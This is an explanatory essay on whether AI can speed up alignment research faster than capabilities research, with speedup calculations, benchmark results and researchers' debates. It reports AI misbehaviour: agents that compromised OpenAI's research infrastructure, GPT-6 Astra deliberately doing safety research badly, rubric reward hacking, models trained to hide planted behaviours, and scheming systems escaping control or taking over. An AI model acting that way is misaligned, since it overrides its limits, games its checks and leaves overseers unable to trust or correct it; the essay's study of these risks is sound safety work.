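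Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, replied that Wentworth had described its limitations reasonably. But he argued that preventing scheming systems from escaping or sabotaging research still deserved a substantial share of safety work. Wentworth thinks early scheming will be either unlikely or easier to fix than the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. About eight months after the essay, Wentworth wrote that they had identified this disagreement but hadn't debated it.

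### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's original plan relied on people finding it easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one. Judging is often easier, as it was for the researchers in Anthropic's April study.

Even when reviewers catch most flawed work, most of what they approve can still be flawed if sound work is rare. Suppose reviewers approve every sound proposal and reject 95% of flawed ones. If only one of 200 proposals is sound, they will approve it and about ten flawed ones, so only 9% of the approved proposals will be sound. If 40 of the 200 are sound, they will approve all 40 and eight flawed ones, so 83% will be sound. Checking is therefore much more useful when agents are already fairly good at the work.

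Repeated attempts weaken the check further. If each flawed proposal has an independent 5% chance of approval, an agent that submits 14 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that keeps submitting proposals until one is approved can therefore get flawed research through without intending to deceive anyone.

It is also easier to confirm a particular error than to establish that there are none. If an AI reviewer points out that an experiment used the wrong comparison group, a person can check. If the reviewer reports no problems, the person can't tell whether the experiment is sound or the reviewer missed something. An overall safety assessment depends heavily on reports that no problems were found.

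Benchmarks chosen in advance can make checking more reliable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes work on measurable failures as comparatively safe to automate, because researchers can use test results instead of open-ended judgement to decide whether a fix works. The study's hidden benchmarks and separate audits support this, but people still have to judge whether success on those tests means a much stronger system will be safe.

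### The record of correcting mistakes

Carlsmith is optimistic about empirical alignment research partly because later experiments have exposed many mistakes in other sciences. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this process has worked well in physics, where researchers can test many ideas directly, but think it has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence. A field can also become less reliable over time. At any given moment, most alignment research could be wrong, and researchers might not be able to tell.

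They argue that alignment can't depend on later correction, because people might discover a mistake only when it causes a catastrophe. This argument is most convincing for systems powerful enough to cause irreversible harm. A company that wrongly cleared a weaker system might discover the problem in time to fix it, as OpenAI did when its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. A gradual approach could therefore expose some errors safely, but only if people discovered them before the system became too powerful to stop and before it influenced the assessment of its successor.

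Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current models are already pretty well aligned. But he doesn't take this as strong evidence that current alignment methods will keep working, because researchers have so far faced an easier version of the problem. People can still understand what models do by reading their transcripts. Bad intentions often appear in misaligned models' written reasoning, and researchers can get these models to misbehave in invented scenarios. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide misalignment better and to do things too complex for people to judge directly.

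He still considers automated alignment research a very good plan. But he argues that people need to work on the hardest problems themselves in the meantime, because otherwise they won't know what they need an automated researcher to do or be able to tell it how well it is doing.

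## What the gap does to the case for using AI on safety work

Alignment research can be sound and still arrive too late. The AI systems that help with it also help build their successors, and the faster they do that, the less time researchers have to make each successor safe. AI help on safety is still worth having then, but the prospect of it becomes a weaker reason to build stronger AI.

### Two feedback loops

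In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that are useful for thinking about this race. In the capabilities loop, AI helps build more capable AI, and in the safety loop, it helps people handle more capable AI safely. The safety loop is harder to keep going, because people can't rely on safety research they can't trust or check. It also depends on the capabilities loop. Carlsmith notes that if people hold capabilities back, AI help on safety stops improving too.

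Carlsmith counts much more than alignment research as part of the safety loop. AI could fix security holes in software, leaving a rogue system fewer computers to break into. It could also watch for rogue activity, forecast risks, or help rival developers agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. He worries less about evaluating most of this work than about evaluating conceptual alignment research, so AI might speed up this work earlier. But he expects that these measures alone can't contain a superintelligence and that people will eventually have to depend on its motivations.

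The safety loop can keep people safe by outpacing the capabilities loop or by helping to restrain it. Outpacing it is harder when AI is better at capabilities research than at safety research, a gap Carlsmith lists among his practical worries as "uneven capability arrival".

He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI can radically improve safety work but can't take control from humanity, given the safeguards around it. There may be no such period. It could also pass too quickly to be useful, or people could fail to get good work out of the systems while it lasted.

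The gap shortens the sweet spot, the period when AI is good at the hardest alignment research but can't yet take control. AI reaches this period later in its development and passes through it faster. Suppose AI becomes good at this research after eight years of capability progress at the old pace, and able to take control after ten. Researchers would have two years to use it at the old pace, but only about three and a half months if AI has made capabilities research seven times as fast. If AI had become good at alignment research after five years of progress instead of eight, they would have had more than eight months, even at the faster pace.

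### The shortfall after one year

A simple calculation shows how much the difference in speed could matter. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose AI does a share *p* of a field's work *s* times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at the old pace. Then

research speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI is 20 times as fast as people at the work it can do in either field. It can do 90% of capabilities research but only 60% of alignment research, because more of alignment research depends on judgement. The speedups are

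capabilities: 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/20) = 1 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 6.9

alignment: 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/20) = 1 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.3.

AI's share of the work in alignment research is two thirds of its share in capabilities research, but it speeds up alignment research only a third as much. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on work that people still do, and alignment research has four times as much of that work as capabilities research.

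Suppose that every year of capability progress requires a year of alignment work, both measured at the old pace. After one calendar year, developers have made 6.9 years of capability progress and alignment researchers have done 2.3 years of work, which leaves a shortfall of about 4.6 years. If the alignment researchers had used no AI, the shortfall would have been 5.9 years. AI help therefore adds 1.3 years of alignment work but closes less than a quarter of the shortfall.

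Nobody knows how much alignment work a year of capability progress requires, and as Griffin pointed out, no common unit measures progress in both fields. But the calculation is informative even without assuming how much is required. For each year of capability progress, the researchers do less than two months of alignment work without AI help and about four months with it, which lets them keep up if four months is enough.

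Suppose a system able to take control from humanity is ten years away at the old pace of capabilities research. At 6.9 times that pace, it arrives in about 17 months. By then, alignment researchers will have done about 1.5 years' worth of work without AI help, or 3.4 years' worth with it. If making such a system safe takes three years of work, they finish in time only with AI help. If it takes one year, they don't need the help, and if it takes thirty, the help is far from enough.

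### Using AI help and building AI to get it

A company that already has this AI system has a strong reason to use it for alignment research. Capabilities research will go 6.9 times as fast whether or not the alignment team uses AI, so the extra 1.3 years of work the team gets done each year is a clear gain.

The help does have drawbacks. *AI for AI safety* mentions that people might try to automate safety work too early, when waiting for a slightly better model would have made the job much easier. They might also understand less of the research as they delegate more of it. But a speedup of 2.3 would outweigh substantial drawbacks. For the team to be worse off than with no AI, preparing the agents and checking their work would have to take up more than half of the researchers' time, on top of the work already counted as theirs.

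Building a stronger system, however, speeds up capabilities research too. Suppose the next system does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but can't do any new kinds of work. Alignment research would go from 2.3 to almost 2.5 times its old pace, and capabilities research from 6.9 to 9.2 times. The yearly shortfall would grow from 4.6 to 6.7 years. As long as people do 40% of alignment research at the old pace, no AI can make the field more than 2.5 times as fast.

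A stronger system would help alignment much more if it also took over some of the work that requires judgement. Suppose it halves the work left to people in both fields, to 5% of capabilities research and 20% of alignment research. The speedups become 10.3 and 4.2. The yearly shortfall grows to 6.1 years, but researchers now do almost five months of alignment work, up from four, for each year of capability progress.

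If AI takes over nearly all the work in both AI development and safety research, the two will end up moving at close to the same speed. That is a real argument for building stronger AI to help with safety. But safety research falls further behind until then, and building the stronger system brings the developer closer to dangerous AI. The argument is strongest if the next system is safe to use and has much better judgement, and weakest if it mainly does familiar work faster.

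In this example, alignment fully keeps up only if AI can do as large a share of alignment research as of capabilities research. Anyone who proposes building a stronger system to help with alignment therefore needs evidence about how much of each kind of research it is likely to be able to do. Showing that it would help alignment researchers is not enough, since almost any improvement would do that.

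### Tools that speed up both fields

The same problem can arise when a company improves how it uses an existing system. Suppose engineers write better software for running alignment experiments, which raises the share of alignment research that AI can do from 60% to 65%. Capabilities researchers adopt the software too, and the share of their work that AI can do rises from 90% to 92%. Alignment research now goes 2.6 times as fast as it did without AI, and capabilities research goes 7.9 times as fast. The yearly shortfall grows from 4.6 to about 5.3 years, even though AI's share of the work rose by more percentage points in alignment research.

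A percentage point matters more when people have less of the work left to do. People's share of capabilities research fell from 10% to 8%, a drop of one fifth, while their share of alignment research fell from 40% to 35%, a drop of one eighth. In this example, if the software raised AI's share of capabilities research by even 0.6 of a percentage point, that would cancel out its benefit to the yearly shortfall.

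But comparing shortfalls after a year makes spillover look worse than it is, because the company with the new software ends the year with more advanced AI. A fairer comparison is how much alignment work the researchers have done by the time AI reaches a given level. By that measure, the software makes almost no difference. Over ten years' worth of capability progress, the researchers do 3.4 years of alignment work without it and 3.3 years with it.

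The table compares these cases. In the last column, a year of capability progress means as much progress as developers made per year before they had AI help.

| Case | Capabilities speedup | Alignment speedup | Shortfall after one year (years) | Alignment work per year of capability progress (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help on alignment | 6.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| AI help on alignment | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
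| AI help with the shared software | 7.9 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Stronger AI that is only faster | 9.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Stronger AI that halves the work left to people | 10.3 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Spillover also matters less if capabilities researchers would soon have written the same software themselves. That is plausible for general research tools, given how much companies already spend on them. The most useful tools help alignment and little else. A better test for hidden objectives would probably qualify, unlike an agent that is better at running machine-learning experiments of any kind.

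### What the calculation leaves out

A shortage of computing power could keep capabilities research well below 6.9 times its old pace. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic in October 2026 was only about twofold. If the shortage held capabilities research to three times its old pace, AI help on alignment would cut the yearly shortfall from 2 years to 0.7. That help would add the same 1.3 years of work as before, but it would close about two thirds of the shortfall instead of less than a quarter. AI help on safety therefore closes more of the shortfall when something else slows capabilities research.

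The calculation also keeps *p* and *s* fixed for a year, but in Carlsmith's loops each new system would raise them, so the shortfall could grow faster every month. It could also shrink if a discovery suddenly let AI do a much larger share of alignment research. A reliable way to tell whether an AI system was being honest might do this, because people could then trust more of its other work.

The value of safety work doesn't always grow steadily with the amount done, either. A safety method that is 90 per cent finished may be worthless if the missing tenth is what would stop a system from seizing power. But a modest method might be enough to make the next system safe, and that system might do the remaining safety work. So years of work are a poor measure of how close researchers are to a method that is good enough.

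Undetected errors could make the shortfall larger than it looks. If half of the 2.3 years of alignment work were wrong, only about 1.2 years of it would be sound and the shortfall would be 5.7 years, almost as large as if the team had used no AI. The company would still believe the shortfall was 4.6 years. If it was waiting for alignment research to reach some target before building the next system, it would build that system too early.

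Finally, Wentworth objected in a comment on *AI for AI safety* that each developer has its own most capable system and its own limit on what it can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. A careful company could eliminate its own shortfall while a rival's grew. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned this in an earlier essay and left it out to keep the framework simple.

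### How much of alignment research AI can do

Leike is the most optimistic of the plan's prominent supporters, mainly because he thinks AI can do nearly all the work. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of the time his team spends on alignment research. Suppose that fraction is 5%, and AI does everything else 20 times as fast. Alignment research would then go about ten times as fast, which is faster than capabilities research in the example above. If Leike is right about how little time these decisions take, there may be hardly any gap.

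His team's timesheets are an uncertain guide to future work, because aligning systems whose outputs people can't understand may take more judgement per experiment. Africa, whose team sees finding the right questions as its main bottleneck, would presumably put the fraction much higher.

Leike also reports an informal poll from around November 2025, in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a team of 75 to 90 people with these tools was worth at least as much as a team of 100 without them, the tools made each person at least 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are more useful as a starting point than as an estimate for today.

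His optimism also depends on alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce, a premise he repeated to 80,000 Hours in 2023. But he doesn't think success is assured, and he warns that AI may improve much faster as it takes over more research, which could leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

Wentworth rejects the plan because he doubts that people can recognise good research where it matters most. If they can't, a higher research speedup mainly gives them a larger number of convincing mistakes. He could agree with Leike about every number in the calculation and still reject the plan, because the calculation counts all completed work as progress.

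### Whether there will be enough time

Carlsmith supports the plan partly because he sees no better alternative. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or powerful AI might take decades to arrive, but people can't count on either. He doubts they could stop AI development worldwide for a long time. Enhancing human researchers, for example by running detailed simulations of human brains on computers, would probably take a long time. He thinks giving up on AI help now would mean discarding the most powerful tool available, though also the most dangerous.

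He admits that the plan could fail in many ways. Even with AI that matches the best human alignment researchers, a company could run out of time or give the work too little computing power. If the early AI systems that do this research turn out to scheme, he thinks people should first look for a different plan. Failing that, they could temporarily use these systems for research that they can check very thoroughly, mainly to learn how to build systems that don't scheme.

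Carlsmith's support therefore depends on how much time people can gain. He says that if they could slow AI development enormously, it would probably make sense to get as far as possible with the labour they trust most, which would be human labour for a while. Even then, he thinks they might want to build an automated alignment researcher before attempting superintelligence. If alignment proved too hard for AI at the level of top human experts, automated research could still be useful because it might produce evidence that convinced people to stop.

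Other researchers see time and effort as decisive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that there won't be enough on the current trajectory, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt's view that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will for international coordination and enough investment in safety.

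### Whether developers can control the pace

Christiano expects to depend on AI for much of alignment but opposes rushing to build the AI that would do it. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that within six months of full automation, AI research could produce more algorithmic progress than people have made in the nearly ten years since the transformer, which would be roughly 18 times the old pace or more. He is very uncertain about when full automation will come and thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

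He also expects an intelligence explosion to make alignment technically harder while making failure more harmful. In the calculation above, each year of capability progress would then require more alignment work than the last. A company whose alignment research kept up at the start could fall behind even if the speedups to its alignment and capabilities research stayed equal.

In September 2026, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By November he sounded more worried. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* as saying that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was looking "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk was significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He was speaking as a private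 citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

Christiano also doubts that companies could slow down once they were close to building superintelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his concern that very powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, would probably leak or be stolen if a company delayed deployment for safety. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, though he concedes that few people share this view.

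His position depends largely on whether developers can control the pace. Continuing for now would be less dangerous if they could reliably stop at the most useful moment. Otherwise, each advance they make hoping for better help with alignment also brings them closer to systems they may be unable to restrain.

### Whether AI can help before it is dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the plan more completely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. According to *AI for AI safety*, as of early 2024 both also believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first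 and let the enhanced humans work out alignment.

On this view, AI help comes in the wrong order, with help building AI arriving before help aligning it. *AI for AI safety* quotes a similar objection from Leahy and colleagues, who argue that people would have to solve alignment before they could use AI safely and effectively to work on it, so a plan that relies on unaligned AI for the solution skips the essential step.

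One premise behind the rejection is that AI won't stay near human level for long. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. If alignment research went the same way, a company might have only months between the first AI that could do expert alignment research and one far beyond anyone's ability to check.

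Go may be a poor comparison for research, because a program can check who has won a game and an AI can play millions of them. AI systems have so far reached expert level on some research tasks long before others. In 2026, Anthropic's agents did useful alignment research on tasks that could be scored, when AI still couldn't take control from humanity. So people have already had something like a sweet spot for this kind of work. It is much less certain that they will have one for the remaining work, which relies heavily on judgement, and uneven capabilities make it less likely.

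The other premise is that alignment is too hard for the people and institutions now attempting it. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to the transcript gustaf posted (*Transcript*, 2026). If Yudkowsky is right, making these institutions' research a few times faster won't be enough, and neither will a system only as good as their best researchers.

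Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about this even if the gap between the two kinds of research were small. Speeding up both equally would let the alignment field do more work per month, but that wouldn't help if the field was working on the wrong ideas. But someone who thinks the field is mostly on the right track has reason to care a great deal about the gap, because the field might need only a few more years' worth of ordinary research.

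## Training AI systems for research that is hard to grade

The gap would narrow if AI systems got better at the parts of alignment research that no program can score. Developers could turn more of those parts into scored tasks, train AI on tasks they can grade and hope the skill carries over, or help people grade work they couldn't judge unaided. All three can fail by rewarding work that satisfies the grader but isn't good.

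### Turning vague problems into scored ones

Researchers can score a search for hidden misbehaviour if they planted the misbehaviour themselves. In an auditing game, they plant it and another team or an AI agent tries to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

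An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each target and submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which implies about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Nobody knows whether accidental misalignment would resemble either kind. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, failed to separate from noise, or failed to turn into a hypothesis.

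AI agents can score close to human experts on one measure of a task and much further behind on another. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. For each one, the agent had to find the best match among 131,072 features, which are patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder identifies in a model's internal activity. The best agent scored 92.9 on whether its chosen features responded to the concept and little else, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. But a feature that responds to Portuguese may have little influence on whether the model writes it. When Tan and colleagues amplified the features to see whether the model's output changed as intended, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

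*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures research taste by testing whether AI models can pick which of two research proposals experts preferred. Experienced safety researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and rated the proposals again. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose confident ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Most models' scores were hard to distinguish from chance.

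This selection made the labels more reliable but also removed many of the hardest cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. A model could therefore learn to match clear expert opinion and still be no help on questions that divide experts. Experts can also agree on something false, as physicists once did about the aether.

These benchmarks each cover a small part of the field. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) proposed a large benchmark in November that would cover many kinds of safety research. It has no tasks or scores yet, but suitable tasks include auditing games, making models resist jailbreaks and small post-training problems. The benchmark would help researchers decide which tasks to give to which models, and companies could compete on it. It might also reveal when a model deliberately does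 safety research badly, which frmsaul says OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing. People would still have to choose what to measure, and there might never be a good way to score some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Once developers train on a benchmark, its score also becomes less informative. An agent trained on AuditBench might learn to recognise traces of the two methods used to plant behaviours, without getting better at finding anything else. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes testing AI on entire measures kept out of training, as well as on new examples within each measure. For auditing, developers could train an agent on models that learned their planted behaviours from documents, then test it on models that learned them from demonstrations. This would show whether the agent's skill was too narrow to transfer between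 methods, but an agent that could find every kind of planted misbehaviour would pass even if it missed misbehaviour that nobody had planted.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Developers could instead train AI on work they can grade and rely on the skill carrying over to work they can't. Skill often carries over from one kind of gradable task to another. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores on six other coding benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points.

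Less of the skill carries over to tasks without right answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy did mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered open-ended chat requests, and its answers were scored by a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The table compares these copies with the original model and with General-Reasoner, an existing model trained on 46 times as many questions, all with checkable answers. The last two columns give each model's win rates against a reference model on open-ended requests, as judged by another AI model.

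| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics raised scores 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. These figures may overstate how much judgement carried over, because a model that starts at 4.3% may mostly need to learn to answer requests properly. General-Reasoner's much larger supply of checkable questions made almost no difference. Chat training, by contrast, improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did. If skill carries over the same way in research, teaching AI systems judgement would also help capabilities research.

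The results for chat are weak evidence about alignment research, because most people can tell which chat answer they prefer. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about writing. They think models write well because people can judge writing reliably and developers have trained models on those judgments, whereas reliable feedback isn't available for research that experts systematically misjudge. They therefore disagree with people who cite models' writing as evidence that training on checkable tasks will carry over to everything else.

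### Training on written criteria

Developers can also grade open-ended work with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI grader checks one at a time. If every criterion describes something desirable, then

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a mathematical answer is a special case of grading with a rubric, where the only criterion is "the answer is correct". Suppose a rubric for research plans gives 3 points for including a control group, 2 for testing a rival explanation and 1 for estimating the plan's cost. A plan that does only the first two scores 5/6, even if it also makes a false claim that no criterion covers.

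The best evidence that rubrics can improve research comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025). In that study, one AI model extracted research goals and rubrics from thousands of published papers. Another model wrote a plan for each goal, and a copy of that model from before training graded the plan using a rubric the planner couldn't see. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Training on medical research goals also improved plans for machine-learning research by 15%, according to a panel of AI graders.

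The experts thought the trained model's plans were more thorough, but found them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't establish whether they would have led to better research. Longer training might have made the plans worse. After about 120 training steps, the scores from the model's own grader kept rising but stopped matching those from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, but point out that a company training the most capable model would have no stronger grader to detect this problem with.

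Training a model against a rubric can make its answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training for medical consultations increased a model's coverage of relevant points by five percentage points but lowered the appropriateness of its answers by 28. When two AI judges compared the answers without seeing a rubric, both preferred the model without rubric training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperGym* that 12% to 34% of the grading criteria in existing datasets for training research planners leaked into the question, so a model could earn reward by paraphrasing the question. They reduced this to 3.7% by writing the questions from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments.

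A better grader solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical questions with a weak grader and a strong one. They measured how often three leading models all rejected a criterion that the grader had newly marked as met. That rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who didn't preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

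Changing the grading criteria during training can help. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction by having a fixed copy of it choose the better of two stories. They added a criterion every 100 steps and gave half the total weight to the newest one, so the model had less time to exploit any one criterion. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas training on a fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

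This works only if the model can recognise better work than it usually produces. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having the model pick the best of several stories it had written, then asking a much stronger model whether the pick was better than a typical one. Running the same test on alignment research would require someone who can already tell which research is better.

### Checking that the skill has carried over

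Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem for any attempt to train on an easier task. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since doing that well could require understanding why models lie. But if the tests are flawed, it could learn to predict their results perfectly without learning anything about honesty. To check whether it had learned about honesty, the developers would have to judge the experiments it designed, which they couldn't do in the first place.

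They could avoid this if they understood generalisation well enough to predict when a skill would carry over. Carlsmith suggests studying how AI generalises from easy tasks to harder ones that people can still grade, and using the results to predict how it will do on tasks they can't. The prediction could still be wrong if AI generalises differently once tasks become too hard for people to grade.

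Carlsmith also warns that relying on checkable tasks might eventually work, but only for AI systems much more powerful and general than today's, which would be more likely to scheme. That would be a poor reason to build stronger AI for help with alignment, because the systems would become dangerous before anyone knew whether their judgement had improved.

### Recursive reward modelling and debate

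Scalable oversight tries to improve the grading itself. Leike and others proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. It builds up from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't:

1. People compare an AI system's answers to tasks they can judge, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences.
2. Developers train an AI system to earn high scores from that reward model.
3. People use the trained system as an assistant to judge a harder task.
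4. Their assisted judgements train a new reward model, which developers use to train a system for the harder task. That system can then help people judge something harder still.

For example, a person reviewing an honesty experiment might have one assistant check the code, another look for earlier results that conflict with the findings, and a third suggest other explanations. The person would then decide how good the experiment was. If an assistant had learned to make bad work look convincing, its mistakes would affect the training of every later system.

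In debate, which Irving and others also proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning. If false claims are harder to defend than to expose, the systems should learn that honest arguments win. The judge may not need to follow the whole argument. If an argument has 300 steps that all have to be true, the opponent can pick the weakest one, and the judge only has to decide whether that step is true.

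Both methods depend on the smaller questions being easier to judge than the original one. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the work were divided into small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points. He expects research at the level of top human experts to be substantially easier to judge than research far beyond that level. Bowkis and colleagues note that some of the smaller questions in alignment would still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real model. Breaking up the problem would help if those judgements were easier than the overall safety assessment, but nobody knows how often they are.

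Their more serious objection is that neither method has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Debate works best for a deductive argument, which fails if any step is false. In a safety assessment, every statement about an individual experiment could be true, but the conclusion could still be badly overconfident if the experiments shared a mistaken assumption, as with the ten tests that had a shared flaw. A debater could point out the assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely it was to be false and how much each experiment depended on it. In recursive reward modelling, an assistant could make that estimate, but training the assistant would require people who could tell good estimates from bad ones. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues that makes this criticism.

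Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new results that capture its lessons. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new results, and its accuracy would be the score. People would then have fewer results to read and combine. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, the new results could score well by reproducing it.

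### Using automated experiments to test the graders

Carlsmith proposes that developers first automate empirical alignment research, which is easier to grade, and then have AI run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual research.

Many of these experiments would use questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge doesn't. For example, physicists who don't specialise in string theory could try to reproduce recent results with help from an AI that had never seen them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate helps people who missed the mistakes to catch them. To test judgement about the future, researchers could have AI forecast events that happened after its training data ended.

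The first step assumes that AI can do empirical research as well as top human experts and that people can tell when it does. AI hasn't reached that level yet. Agents do well when a program scores their work, but the Princeton-led study found that they ran weak experiments and drew conclusions too quickly on open-ended questions. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that he underestimates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. As an example, the reader described looking up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and finding very different numbers. If conceptual problems like this are common in empirical alignment research, it will be harder to automate than Carlsmith hopes.

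But part of the plan could start before AI reaches that level. Today's agents could try thousands of debate formats and keep the ones that most often led judges to the right answer, because a program can score the judges' answers. People would still have to choose test questions that resembled the ones in alignment, because a format that helps physicists judge string theory might not help anyone judge a safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that the experiments might show even the best oversight methods don't help much, which would be worth knowing before relying on them.

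### Training graders with weak-to-strong methods

In Anthropic's April study, agents searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's often mistaken labels. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a method that worked across many kinds of task, developers could use it to train graders for vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. People would label plans as good or bad, making some mistakes, and a strong model would learn from those labels to judge plans better than the people could. Its judgements could then help train automated researchers.

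The first step has to produce a method that works on tasks very different from the ones agents used to find it, including tasks where nobody can measure its success. So far, the evidence is mixed. The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics and less well to code. Another method made the student worse than its teacher on code. The only method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no clear improvement.

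The method also has to work when people make consistent mistakes. A strong model can ignore a teacher's random errors because they don't fit any pattern. But if people consistently overrate ambitious plans, the strong model may learn to overrate them too. The weak model in the April study also made consistent mistakes, but they may differ from the ones human researchers make when judging alignment work.

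Researchers could use TASTE to test the proposal by training a model on people's first, less reliable ratings and checking whether it agreed better with the labels chosen after discussion. The benchmark currently has only 92 pairs, which is too few for this test. A method that closed half the gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers would raise its score by 8.5 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take roughly 1,000 pairs.

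## Directing AI labour to safety and slowing capabilities research

Even if nobody finds a way to teach AI systems better judgement, companies can give safety research more of the available AI labour or hold back capabilities research. Both slow a company's progress on its products, and its rivals may not accept the same slowdown.

### Reserving computing power for safety

A company decides how much AI labour goes to safety when it divides up its computing power. If safety research has much the smaller share, moving computing power to it speeds it up by a far larger percentage than it slows capabilities research. Suppose safety research gets 10% and capabilities research gets 90%. Under the square-root rule that Cotra uses, doubling safety's share to 20% would make safety research 41% faster and capabilities research only about 6% slower. If AI agents running on the same chips also did all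 the work, safety research would go twice as fast and capabilities research 11% slower.

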